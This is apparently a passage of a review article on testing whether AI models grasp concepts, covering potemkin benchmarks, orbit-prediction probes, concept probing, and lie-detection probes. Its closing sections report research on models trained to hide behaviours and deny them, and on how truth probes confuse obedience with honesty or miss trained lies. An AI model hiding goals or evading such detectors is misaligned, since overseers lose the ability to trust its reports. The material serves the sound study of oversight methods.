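Some failures may also have little to do with the concept. One game theory task was to invent a game in which a certain action is the best response to an opponent who chooses among three actions with given probabilities. A model could use the correct meaning of "best response" and still get the arithmetic wrong.

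The team's opening example has a similar problem. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then produced words that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues say no human would give this combination of answers, but a person who knows what a rhyme is can also write a bad one and notice the mistake. In Firestone's terms, this could be a failure of performance rather than competence.

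### Models that reject their own answers

A model might have a wrong but consistent idea of a concept, or it might have conflicting ideas. To distinguish these cases, the team asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of the 32 concepts. In a separate request, they asked each model whether its own text was an example. The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the model's answer conflicts with what it was asked to write.

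They also developed an automatic test that works for any subject with exam questions:

1. Give the model a question from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions.
2. If it answers correctly, have it write five more questions about the same concept.
3. Have it answer each new question, then write a second version of the answer with a subtle error.
4. Ask it to grade the answers.
5. Count how often it rejects its intended right answer or accepts the altered one, and double the result.

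The table shows the results for the models that took every test. The averages for incoherence and the automatic test also include OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini.

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit | Incoherence | Automatic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
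| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

The average of 0.62 means that models gave an unexpected grade 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, but the test misses the error when a model accepts its own wrong answer.

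In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but did not accept that answer when grading it. The test rightly counts this as an error. But it also counts arithmetic mistakes, ambiguous questions and altered answers that are still correct, so its result is better described as a lower bound on errors of all kinds than on misunderstood concepts.

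The team concludes that the failures reflect incoherent ideas as well as wrong ones. The scores support this much more strongly for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet than for DeepSeek-R1, whose answers almost always matched its own classifications but which still failed about half of the editing tasks. The LessWrong critique points out that reasoning models were more coherent but did no better on the automatic test. For example, o3-mini had an incoherence score of only 0.03 but scored 0.66 on the automatic test. A model's own examples may be typical ones that are easy to classify, so a low incoherence score doesn't show that the model can handle difficult cases.

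### How often people would fail

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people. They argue that the tasks aren't too hard, and they show mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. But they chose these examples to illustrate such mistakes, so the examples don't show how often people would fail the tasks.

The missing human baseline matters because the argument assumes that people who can define a concept correctly also understand it. The LessWrong critic objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a model that defines a concept correctly but can't apply it could be failing in the same way people do. The critic still doubts that people's error rates would be as high as the models'.

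The team partly addressed this by requiring models to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. This only modestly increased how often a model then answered all ten further questions correctly. But that is a strict standard, since a student with a 90% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

People also make many mistakes when they apply unfamiliar concepts. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), 150 people saw three examples of each of 18 classes and then assigned new objects to them. The most common human answer matched the official one only 63% of the time, partly because some edges were hard to tell apart. The paper argues that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept of a cat. The participants learned from examples instead of definitions,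 so 63% isn't a human baseline for the potemkin tasks, but it shows why researchers need to measure one.

Some of the answers used for grading are debatable too. For the psychological biases, the team used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In one, a 19-year-old worries because his girlfriend is secretive about her phone. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, such as "naive cynicism", and the majority view counted as correct. The models' classification rates were generally worse on these posts than on game theory, where correct answers are easier to establish.

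### Definitions and newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the potemkin benchmark with the leading models of 2026. The closest test is by Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by removing a phrase or replacing words with related ones. For instance, they deleted "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter. They then asked models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 whether each definition was correct.

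Most models caught the false definitions but also rejected many true ones, sometimes by inventing faults. The researchers had expected models to accept the true definitions and miss subtle errors. Catching errors is weak evidence of understanding in a model that tends to reject everything. Opus 4.6, by contrast, often accepted definitions even after noticing something wrong with them.

Newer models can therefore still judge definitions unreliably. But a shortened definition may be imprecise without being clearly false, and a reader told to look for errors could reasonably find fault with an official definition. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model can apply the terms, so it can't show whether potemkin rates have fallen.

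### From orbits to forces

Two of the potemkin researchers, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan, also worked on *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which uses planetary orbits instead of definitions to test what a network has learned. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and cannonballs. The paper tests whether a network that predicts orbits as Kepler did has also learned Newton's mechanics.

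They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. It was very accurate in systems it had never seen. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets hadn't moved.

Under Newton's laws, a system's future depends on its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. A network that had learned these laws should use the state in other tasks. The team tested this with an inductive-bias probe, which retrains a network on small new tasks to see which regularities it extends to new cases.

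### How the inductive-bias probe works

The probe is easiest to follow in a simple world that Vafa compares to a frog on a row of lily pads. A network receives only the frog's moves (left, right or stay). If the frog starts on the first pad, "right, left, right" and "stay, right, stay" both end on the second. A network that tracks which pad the frog is on should treat these two sequences alike.

1. Train the network to predict the frog's next move.
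2. Give every pad a random label, 0 or 1.
3. Retrain the network to predict the label of the frog's final pad, using 100 labelled examples.
4. Record the labels it predicts for new sequences.
5. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.

The examples in a task may not reveal every pad's label, so the network's predictions on any one task don't have to be right. The scores instead measure the pattern across all the tasks. One measures how consistently the network gives the same label to sequences that end on the same pad, and the other measures how well it separates sequences that end on different pads. Both are needed, because a network that always answered "0" would do perfectly on the first. Vafa and colleagues scale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

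Networks did well with two or three pads but worse as the number grew. With five pads, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same pad alike and 0.68 for separating different pads.

The networks also did poorly on the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of black and white discs. After training on 20 million games, they predicted legal moves more than 99% of the time. But when the researchers retrained them to reconstruct the board, some often produced a board with the wrong discs but the same legal moves. Predicting legal moves had required only part of the information about the board, and the networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike.

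A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful about the state. The trained Othello transformer scored 0.62 at separating different boards, while an untrained copy scored 0.84, and the two were equal on the other measure. Yet the trained version was much better at learning which player had more discs on the board, with 96% accuracy compared with 75%. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores generally transferred better to such tasks, but this comparison is an exception.

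For orbits, the state varies continuously, so two states can be more or less alike. The researchers made 100 small tasks in which the answer was a simple function of the Newtonian state, and retrained the network separately on each. For two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, they calculated:

similarity = −(average over tasks of [prediction for xᵢ − prediction for xⱼ]²)

They then did the same for an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state directly. If the transformer used the state, its predictions should have been similar for the same pairs of inputs as the oracle's were. Instead, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

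### Five formulas for gravity

To make the failure easier to interpret, the team retrained the transformer to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives its strength as:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers first gave the network 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then retrained it on 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on its predictions for others. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies:

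| Sample | Formula fitted to the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the equations resembles Newton's law, and three don't include distance. The same search recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the method can work when the predictions are good.

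The results show that the transformer failed to apply Newton's law, but not that it used the five laws found by the formula search instead. Vafa and colleagues go further than this evidence when they say it behaves as if it makes up a different law for each sample. The five samples are random selections of points from one test set, and the same retrained network made all the predictions. If its errors follow no simple pattern, a formula search will still return a formula, and may return a different one for each sample.

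The oracle also received the masses, which gave it an important advantage. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a heavy sun, so the transformer couldn't reliably infer it from positions. The researchers reduced this problem by including two known forces from every test orbit in the retraining data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose effects on each other are easier to see. This network still did poorly on the probe, and the formula search returned F ∝ m₁ / eʳ.

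### Whether larger models would do better

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling this network a "foundation model", a term that usually refers to large models with many uses. It estimates that the largest language models of the time had one to two trillion parameters, about 10,000 times as many as the orbit transformer. A larger model might succeed where this one failed. Vafa limited the claim in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), saying that the team's question about such models was "have they done it so far", not what they can do.

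The team ran a small test with three large models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and ten true force values, and asked it to predict the remaining values. Most predictions were poor. The prompt described the planet and the sun but called the values only "outcomes", so the models had to work out that they were forces.

A physicist might have found the pattern by trying a few simple rules. In the example prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is about 0.00002908. The squared distance from the sun is 26.06² + 7.01², or about 728, and multiplying it by the outcome gives 0.0212. Another known point gives the same product. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other position predicts the missing value there. With ten known values, someone could check this rule against alternatives. The models' failure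 is more informative than the transformer's because they had been trained on a great deal of physics. But the test covered only five solar systems, and these models are no longer current.

### A network with a short memory

*From Kepler to Newton*, by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), offers an explanation for the transformer's failure and a way to change it. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network started training with no information that neighbouring bins were close together in space. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had recovered this order only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

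They therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This made predictions drift, because a small error in one position affects every later one. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the networks better at correcting such errors. With suitable settings, these networks predicted orbits more accurately than networks that used bins.

The remaining change was to limit how many past positions the network could see. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws imply approximately:

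next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Gravity determines the acceleration from the current position, so two positions are enough to predict the next one. Linear models fitted to the internal activations of a network limited to two positions predicted the force with an R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. For a network given 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for force and 0.998 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian.

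This is good evidence that a network's design affects which regularities it learns, but weaker evidence that the network discovered Newton's law. Every orbit in the simulation had a sun of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Rearranging the equation above also gives the acceleration from three successive positions, so a network that accurately predicts the next position from the last two has almost calculated the force already. The researchers didn't run the inductive-bias probe or recover a formula from the network's predictions. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work by Lemos and colleagues that recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

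The Keplerian network also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points reduces the effect of noise. Training only for accurate orbits therefore doesn't favor networks that compute forces. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Newtonian version would perform better in situations far outside its training distribution, but they didn't test this.

Systems that act can also succeed at a task despite making inaccurate predictions. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested agents that learn an internal model of how their actions change the environment. The agents performed simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Some that learned from images did well even though their internal models soon made poor predictions. When the researchers made one such agent, TD-MPC2, plan using only its internal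 model, its performance fell sharply on two of the three tasks, so other parts of the agent had evidently compensated for the model's errors.

### What each test asks of a concept

The potemkin benchmark checks whether a system can use one concept in several ways that people expect to go together. For example, someone who can define a haiku should also be able to recognise and write one. The orbit test checks whether a system can use a concept to learn something new, by predicting the remaining forces from a few known ones. In both tests, a correct answer to a familiar question is not enough, but the system does not have to reach its answers as people do. ConceptARC, by contrast, required models to state the rule they had used.

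A system could pass one test and fail the other. The orbit transformer can't define anything, but a similar network with the right inductive bias might extend Newton's law to new planets. A language model might define, recognise and give examples of gravity, but fail to detect that a column of unlabelled numbers follows an inverse-square law.

People wouldn't necessarily pass either test. Many would probably fail some of the potemkin tasks, especially those that combine game theory with arithmetic, though nobody has measured how many. Kepler predicted orbits very well but would have failed the force test, and Newton found the law only decades later. The transformer's failure therefore doesn't put it below the standard of a person who has seen only orbits. The large language models' failure is harder to excuse, because their training data included Newton's law and they only had to recognise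 where it applied.

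## Looking for concepts inside a model

Liu and colleagues used a probe to recover gravitational force from the internal activations of their orbit network. A probe is a small classifier or formula that researchers fit to a trained network's activations to find out whether they encode something. Unlike the inductive-bias probe in the earlier orbit study, this kind of probe leaves the network unchanged. But it also learns from examples, so it can pick up a correlate of a concept just as the network can. Probing may therefore be a less direct test of whether a network has a concept than it seems.

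### Building a probe

To build a probe for "horse", researchers usually take four steps:

1. Collect pictures with and without horses.
2. Run each picture through the network and record the activations of one layer as a list of numbers, z.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups.
4. Test the classifier on new pictures.

The classifier is a list of weights v and a number b, chosen so that:

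v · z + b > 0 for pictures with a horse

v · z + b < 0 for pictures without one

The list v has one weight for each activation, so it defines a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call this direction a concept activation vector, usually after scaling it to length 1. A simpler way to find one is to subtract averages:

v = average z with the concept − average z without it

Suppose a layer has only two activations, one that is high for manes and long legs and one that is high for grass. Pictures with horses average (3, 4) and other pictures average (1, 1), so v is (2, 3). The threshold halfway between the scores of these two averages is 11.5. A horse on a beach, with activations (3, 0), scores 2 × 3 + 3 × 0 = 6, so the probe misses it. The probe also classifies an empty meadow as a horse, because its activations of (1, 4) give a score of 14. Grass has the larger weight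 because its average activation differed more between the two groups.

### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how much of a probe's accuracy could come from correlates. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 false positives, which were pictures the probe had wrongly labelled as containing the object. They trained a second probe to tell these false positives from other pictures without the object, so its training data contained no examples of the concept.

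On new pictures, the ordinary probes found the objects with an average accuracy of 81%, and the probes trained without the concept scored 74%. Guessing would give 50%. The two directions for an object were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

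Some of the similarity comes from the design, because the first probe chose the second one's training pictures. A false positive can also share real features with the object, as a cow does with a horse, so the second probe didn't necessarily rely on scenery alone. But the accuracy figures show that a probe can score well without training on any examples of its concept.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three other measures. One of them, hard accuracy, is a probe's accuracy on test pictures with their backgrounds replaced by random ones. In a further set of runs, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1% with the random backgrounds. The new backgrounds may also have disrupted the network's processing of the objects, so the probes may not be responsible for the whole drop.

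The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for a concept that comes from the part of the picture showing the object. Ordinary probes scored only 0.16. Maps of this evidence showed that probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of a picture, perhaps because those corners show whether there is sky. Training probes to locate the object, and to use the same weights everywhere in the picture, raised the segmentation score to 0.23 and hard accuracy to 60.7%.

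The remaining measure, augmentation robustness, tests changes that should not matter, such as flipping the picture. If Δz is the resulting change in the activations, then:

robustness = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

All the probes scored above 0.9, but high scores are easy to get in a space with thousands of dimensions, where almost any direction is nearly at right angles to a given change.

### Present, used or only correlated

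People can use a probe to support three different claims about a model, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information that predicts the concept | Measure the probe's accuracy on new examples |
| The model uses this information | Change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes as expected |
| The direction follows the concept and not a correlate | Test the probe on examples where the concept and the correlate occur separately |

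To test whether a network uses a direction, researchers often calculate whether a small step along it would raise the network's score for a class. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that a step in the "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes, so the network's answers depend on something in that direction. But if the direction represents a mixture of dogs and lawns, the test can't show which of the two affects the scores.

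Building a model around named concepts doesn't remove the problem. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-labelled concepts, then uses those predictions to choose its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers covered the part of a picture that showed a concept. The models still predicted some of the covered concepts, so they must have relied on something else in the picture.

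### Dividing the credit between concepts

Probes usually test one concept at a time, which can make a model appear to use concepts that it ignores. For example, a model that diagnoses patients from brain scans might rely on the patient's sex. If men and women in the test data have different incomes, a probe for income may do well even if the model doesn't use income in its diagnosis.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, introduce a method that considers all the labelled concepts together, along with the outcome the model predicts:

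1. Find the combination of concepts and the combination of activations that vary together most strongly.
2. Remove this shared pattern and look for the next one, stopping when a new pattern would explain less than 1% of the association between concepts and activations.
3. Divide the variation that each pattern explains among the concepts, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Later concepts get credit only for what the earlier ones leave unexplained.

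The result is a set of shares for each layer:

1 = shares of the concepts + share of the outcome + unexplained share

The team first tested ICON on simulated images, where they could calculate the right answer. Only 15 of 100 concepts influenced the network's activations. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the true shares and 1 is complete disagreement, ICON's error in the layer before the output was 0.22. The best of seven other methods scored 0.39. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave the irrelevant ones rose to 8 to 12 times its earlier level, while the importance ICON gave them rose by at most 20%. At the output, a standard statistical method did slightly better than ICON (0.14 versus 0.15).

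The next test used real photographs of skin, with the circular view of a microscope lens added to some pictures of melanoma. A network trained without these altered pictures could not have learned the lens as a shortcut, but linear probes still attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the lens when it often accompanied melanoma in the test pictures. ICON attributed less than 1% to it in the last two layers. As the number of altered pictures in training increased, ICON's figure at the output rose to 43%. The early layers encoded the lens whether or not a network had learned the shortcut, so finding it there would have revealed little about the diagnosis.

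Rane and colleagues also examined a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When the team retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This strongly supports ICON's result because the retraining test doesn't depend on how ICON calculates attributions.

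For a network that predicts age from brain scans, a linear probe ranked employment status as the most important concept after age, but ICON gave it almost no importance. A statistical test that accounted for age and the other leading concepts found no significant link between employment status and the predictions. ICON also left about 22% of the variation in the output unexplained, a sign that the list of concepts may be incomplete.

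However, ICON's rule for dividing credit is a convention, so when a model uses two correlated concepts, one of them may get most of the credit they share. The method also only observes activations, so the team recommends following it with more direct tests.

### Changing the activations

One direct test is to alter a concept inside the model and see what else changes. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject matter, and controlled how often two properties, such as a positive tone and a scientific subject, occurred together. In two small language models, linear probes identified the properties about equally well until the correlation reached 0.5, then got worse.

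For the alterations, the team used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. Most features tracked just one property, but raising the feature most closely tied to a property changed other properties too. On average, the change in the intended property was 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined change in the others, depending on the model and type of autoencoder. So a feature can respond to one concept but influence several. The side effects might be smaller in practice, because the team raised each feature to five times its normal maximum.

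In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) mapped the links between such features in vision transformers. They ranked each link in these "concept circuits" by its strength multiplied by how often both features are active together. To test whether the highest-ranked features mattered, they replaced the top ten for a class with their average values. This lowered CLIP's accuracy across 50 ImageNet classes from 60% to 22%, and that of a transformer trained on ImageNet labels from 70% to 44%. When they replaced ten random features instead, CLIP's accuracy was 66%.

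Researchers can also use the circuits to look for correlates that nobody has named. The researchers looked for features that strongly influence a class but are seldom active in pictures of it. They found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, which both match earlier findings. But their scheme labels a feature "causal" if it is influential and often present, so it could treat snow as part of the concept of a wolf if most wolf pictures included snow. Chen and colleagues also raised CLIP's accuracy on pictures of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset from 48% to 71% by removing background features, but they already knew that the background was the correlate.

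### Truth on new topics and in new words

Probes matter for AI safety because a language model might output a statement that its activations represent as false. A reliable probe for truth or deception could detect this. Researchers train such probes on known truths and lies, but they want to use them on lies that nobody has labelled. They usually report AUROC, another name for the AUC used with the chest X-rays. A score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing, and 0 means that a probe always ranks false answers above true ones.

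*Rift* (2026) trained separate probes on a small model's honest and false answers about geography, science and history, using 12 facts per topic. Each probe scored a perfect 1.0 on the two topics it wasn't trained on. But the honest and false answers came from different prompt templates, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the template. Testing on new topics with the same templates can't reveal whether they did, just as testing an image classifier on new photographs of wolves on snow can't reveal whether it relies on the snow.

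Changing the wording is a harder test. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were nearly perfect on the first kind and almost completely backwards on the second. A probe that detected only whether the city and country belong together would produce the same pattern. Probes in the middle layers did well on both kinds.

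*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had also questioned the claim that truth probes fail on negation, suggesting that the result depends more on the language model than on the probe. However, it counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard.

Probes generalize less well to statements that require more reasoning steps. A probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained the information. Adding a question such as "Is the following correct?" to the prompt also changed the directions that probes found. The models tested had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

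In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on truths about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but these probes scored only about 0.55 when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on every kind of data together worked on all of them, so a general truth direction exists. The researchers warn that new types of deception could still evade it.

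The general direction may also be less important to the model than its readability suggests. When Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of a smaller Llama model along directions for particular kinds of truth, the model's preference for correct answers usually grew slightly, but shifting them along the general direction weakened that preference. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise found that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it did not always coincide.

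Separate probes for each type of deception have not clearly solved the transfer problem. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe designed for a given type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases.

### Obedience mistaken for honesty

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the correlates behind such failures. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models, half of them given while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This is a broad definition, since an actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying in the usual sense, but a user could still be misled.

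Most existing probes separated the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones. However, the prompt alone was enough to do that, because only the false answers followed a character prompt. The team therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt. They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with a possible correlate:

- In the likelihood test, examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer more probable than a true one.
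- In the belief test, the model plays a character who privately believes something false.
- In the compliance test, the true answer breaks an instruction. For instance, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]".

The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. Each row describes the data used to train a probe.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
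|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
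| The team's new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the compliance test, and the remaining one ranked answers completely backwards on the belief test. The probes had evidently learned to associate truth with following instructions, because honest answers are usually true and also follow instructions.

A probe like this could mislead its user. Suppose a company orders its AI assistant to tell customers that a faulty heater is safe. The probe could rate the lie as honest, and flag the assistant as dishonest if it disobeyed and told the truth. The company might trust the probe because it had done well on ordinary tests, where obedience and honesty go together.

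The new probe's training data included prompts that order the model to give wrong answers. Truth and obedience often conflicted in that data, so the probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising. Its score of 0.98 with the same character prompt is better evidence, because its training data did not include those characters. But von Klinski and colleagues expect that other correlates remain. On the newer Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three correlate tests but scored only 0.17 with the same character prompt.

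### Lies that come from training

The most worrying lies would come from a model whose training gave it something to hide, rather than from one prompted to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) created 13 such models by training two openly available Qwen models to have hidden behaviours and deny them. One assumed that every user was female but claimed not to know the user's gender. The team checked the models' written reasoning for signs of the hidden belief, since a model that sincerely believed its denial wouldn't be lying.

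The table compares these lies with lies that a model was prompted to tell. Balanced accuracy averages a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, a probe trained on honest and dishonest prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

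A separate language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the team had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning. The Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so it often ranked lies above honest answers. Part of its failure came from its threshold, which had been set on ordinary conversations and no longer suited these models.

More encouragingly, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to do better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could be useful alongside other checks, but are far from reliable enough to justify being, for example, 95% sure that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

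The difference matters most when lies are rare. The researchers also found an error in how earlier work had set the Apollo probe's threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught from at least 96% to 73.2%, with false alarms on 1% of honest answers. If 100 of 100,000 answers were lies, the corrected probe would catch about 73 of them and also flag about 999 honest answers. Only about 7% of the flagged answers would be lies, though the flags could still help people decide which answers to investigate.
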